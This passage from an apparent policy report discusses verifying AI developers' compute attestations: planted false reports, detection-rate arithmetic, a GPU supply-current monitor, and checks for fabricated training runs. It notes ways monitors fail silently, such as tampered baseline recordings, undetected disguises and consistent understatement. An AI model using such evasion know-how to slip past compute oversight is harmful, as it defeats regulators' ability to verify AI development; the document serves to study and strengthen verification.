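Trial runs of known size provide more certainty. A neutral laboratory trains models on chips it has metered itself, then writes attestations for them, some true and some false. At the price used earlier, about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^22 would cost about $7,000. A full test of 88 runs, 29 with false attestations and 59 with true ones, would cost about $620,000, roughly as much as one of the cheaper company audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. Some of the runs with true attestations should use different hardware from the verifier's, because Baker and colleagues identify hardware differences as one reason a repeated run may not match the original. Small runs can't show whether a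 verifier would notice 8,000 missing chips in a large data centre, so a few developers would also have to open a full-size run to precise measurement. OpenAI's *Improving verifiability in AI development* similarly recommended that one or more laboratories measure a single project's compute in great detail and publish the lessons.

### Why real attestations aren't enough

There are too few real reports to show how well verifiers perform, although waiting for those results would be cheaper. If developers file 20 attestations a year and 10 per cent are false, there will be two false ones a year. A verifier that catches both could still have a true detection rate as low as 22 per cent, because at that rate it would have a 5 per cent chance of catching both. Collecting 29 false reports would take about fifteen years, by which time the chips, training methods and verifiers would all have changed.

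The regulator also wouldn't know that there had been two false reports. It sees only those that the verifier catches and any that an employee or journalist exposes later. A year without objections could mean that every developer was honest or that the verifier missed the false reports, and a year with five objections could mean a better verifier or less honest developers. Dean and Larsen's forecast of a 6 per cent error in company-wide disclosures would be just as hard to test on real reports alone.

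### Pilots and laboratory tests

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from a field pilot in which a verifier checked a developer's real compute report. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot system the firm is building to repeat declared work, but gives no results. In the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, the makers of another tool demonstrated a signed record of how one model was trained and tested. They put the overhead at about 10 per cent of the compute, but gave no detection rate.

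Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested in the laboratory how often a monitor missed hidden training and how often it raised false alarms. He attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip, recorded the current during permitted work, when the chip was answering requests or idle, and fitted a statistical model to flag any current that differed. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which he hid training among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

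By the same arithmetic as for planted errors, detecting all 188 episodes would normally suggest a miss rate below 2 per cent. But the episodes were all of one type, on one chip, on one day, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of evasion. False alarms might also be a problem. At one per 8.8 hours for each chip, 12,000 chips would produce about 1,400 an hour. A single alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but a verifier watching a whole cluster would have to combine the chips' signals before contacting anyone.

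Kimpson also found that a monitor can fail without any sign of it. If the recording of permitted work is incomplete or the operator has tampered with it, the monitor may miss hidden training while raising no alarms on permitted work. Running known training on the chip, which amounts to a planted error, exposes some of these failures but not all. Earlier detectors he cites identified training with 97 or 98 per cent accuracy but did much worse against some disguises they hadn't been fitted to.

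The size of a lie also affects whether a check catches it. *SciCheck* (2026) tested a method for detecting fabricated training runs on small models. The method rejected 0 to 4.4 per cent of honest runs, depending on the type of model. It accepted none of the most heavily fabricated runs, 2 to 4 per cent of the moderately fabricated ones, and 31 to 47 per cent of the mildest. If 10 per cent of reported runs were mildly fabricated and the method accepted 47 per cent of those, about 5 per cent of the accepted runs would be false.

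Combining methods should help, though the evidence so far is partly theoretical. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates the worst-case amount of hidden computation that a verifier could miss if it reads a power meter and knows the declared number format. Repeating the declared work on the verifier's own hardware would lower that amount by about 70 per cent under certain conditions.

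Brundage and colleagues want leading developers to help pilot the more demanding kinds of audit. They also want companies, insurers and philanthropists to fund independent studies of audit quality and publish the results. For compute, the pilot could begin with the small trial runs, which don't require a developer to reveal anything. The regulator should publish both error rates for each kind of lie, because an average could hide that a verifier can't detect consistent understatement, which is the lie a careful developer would choose.
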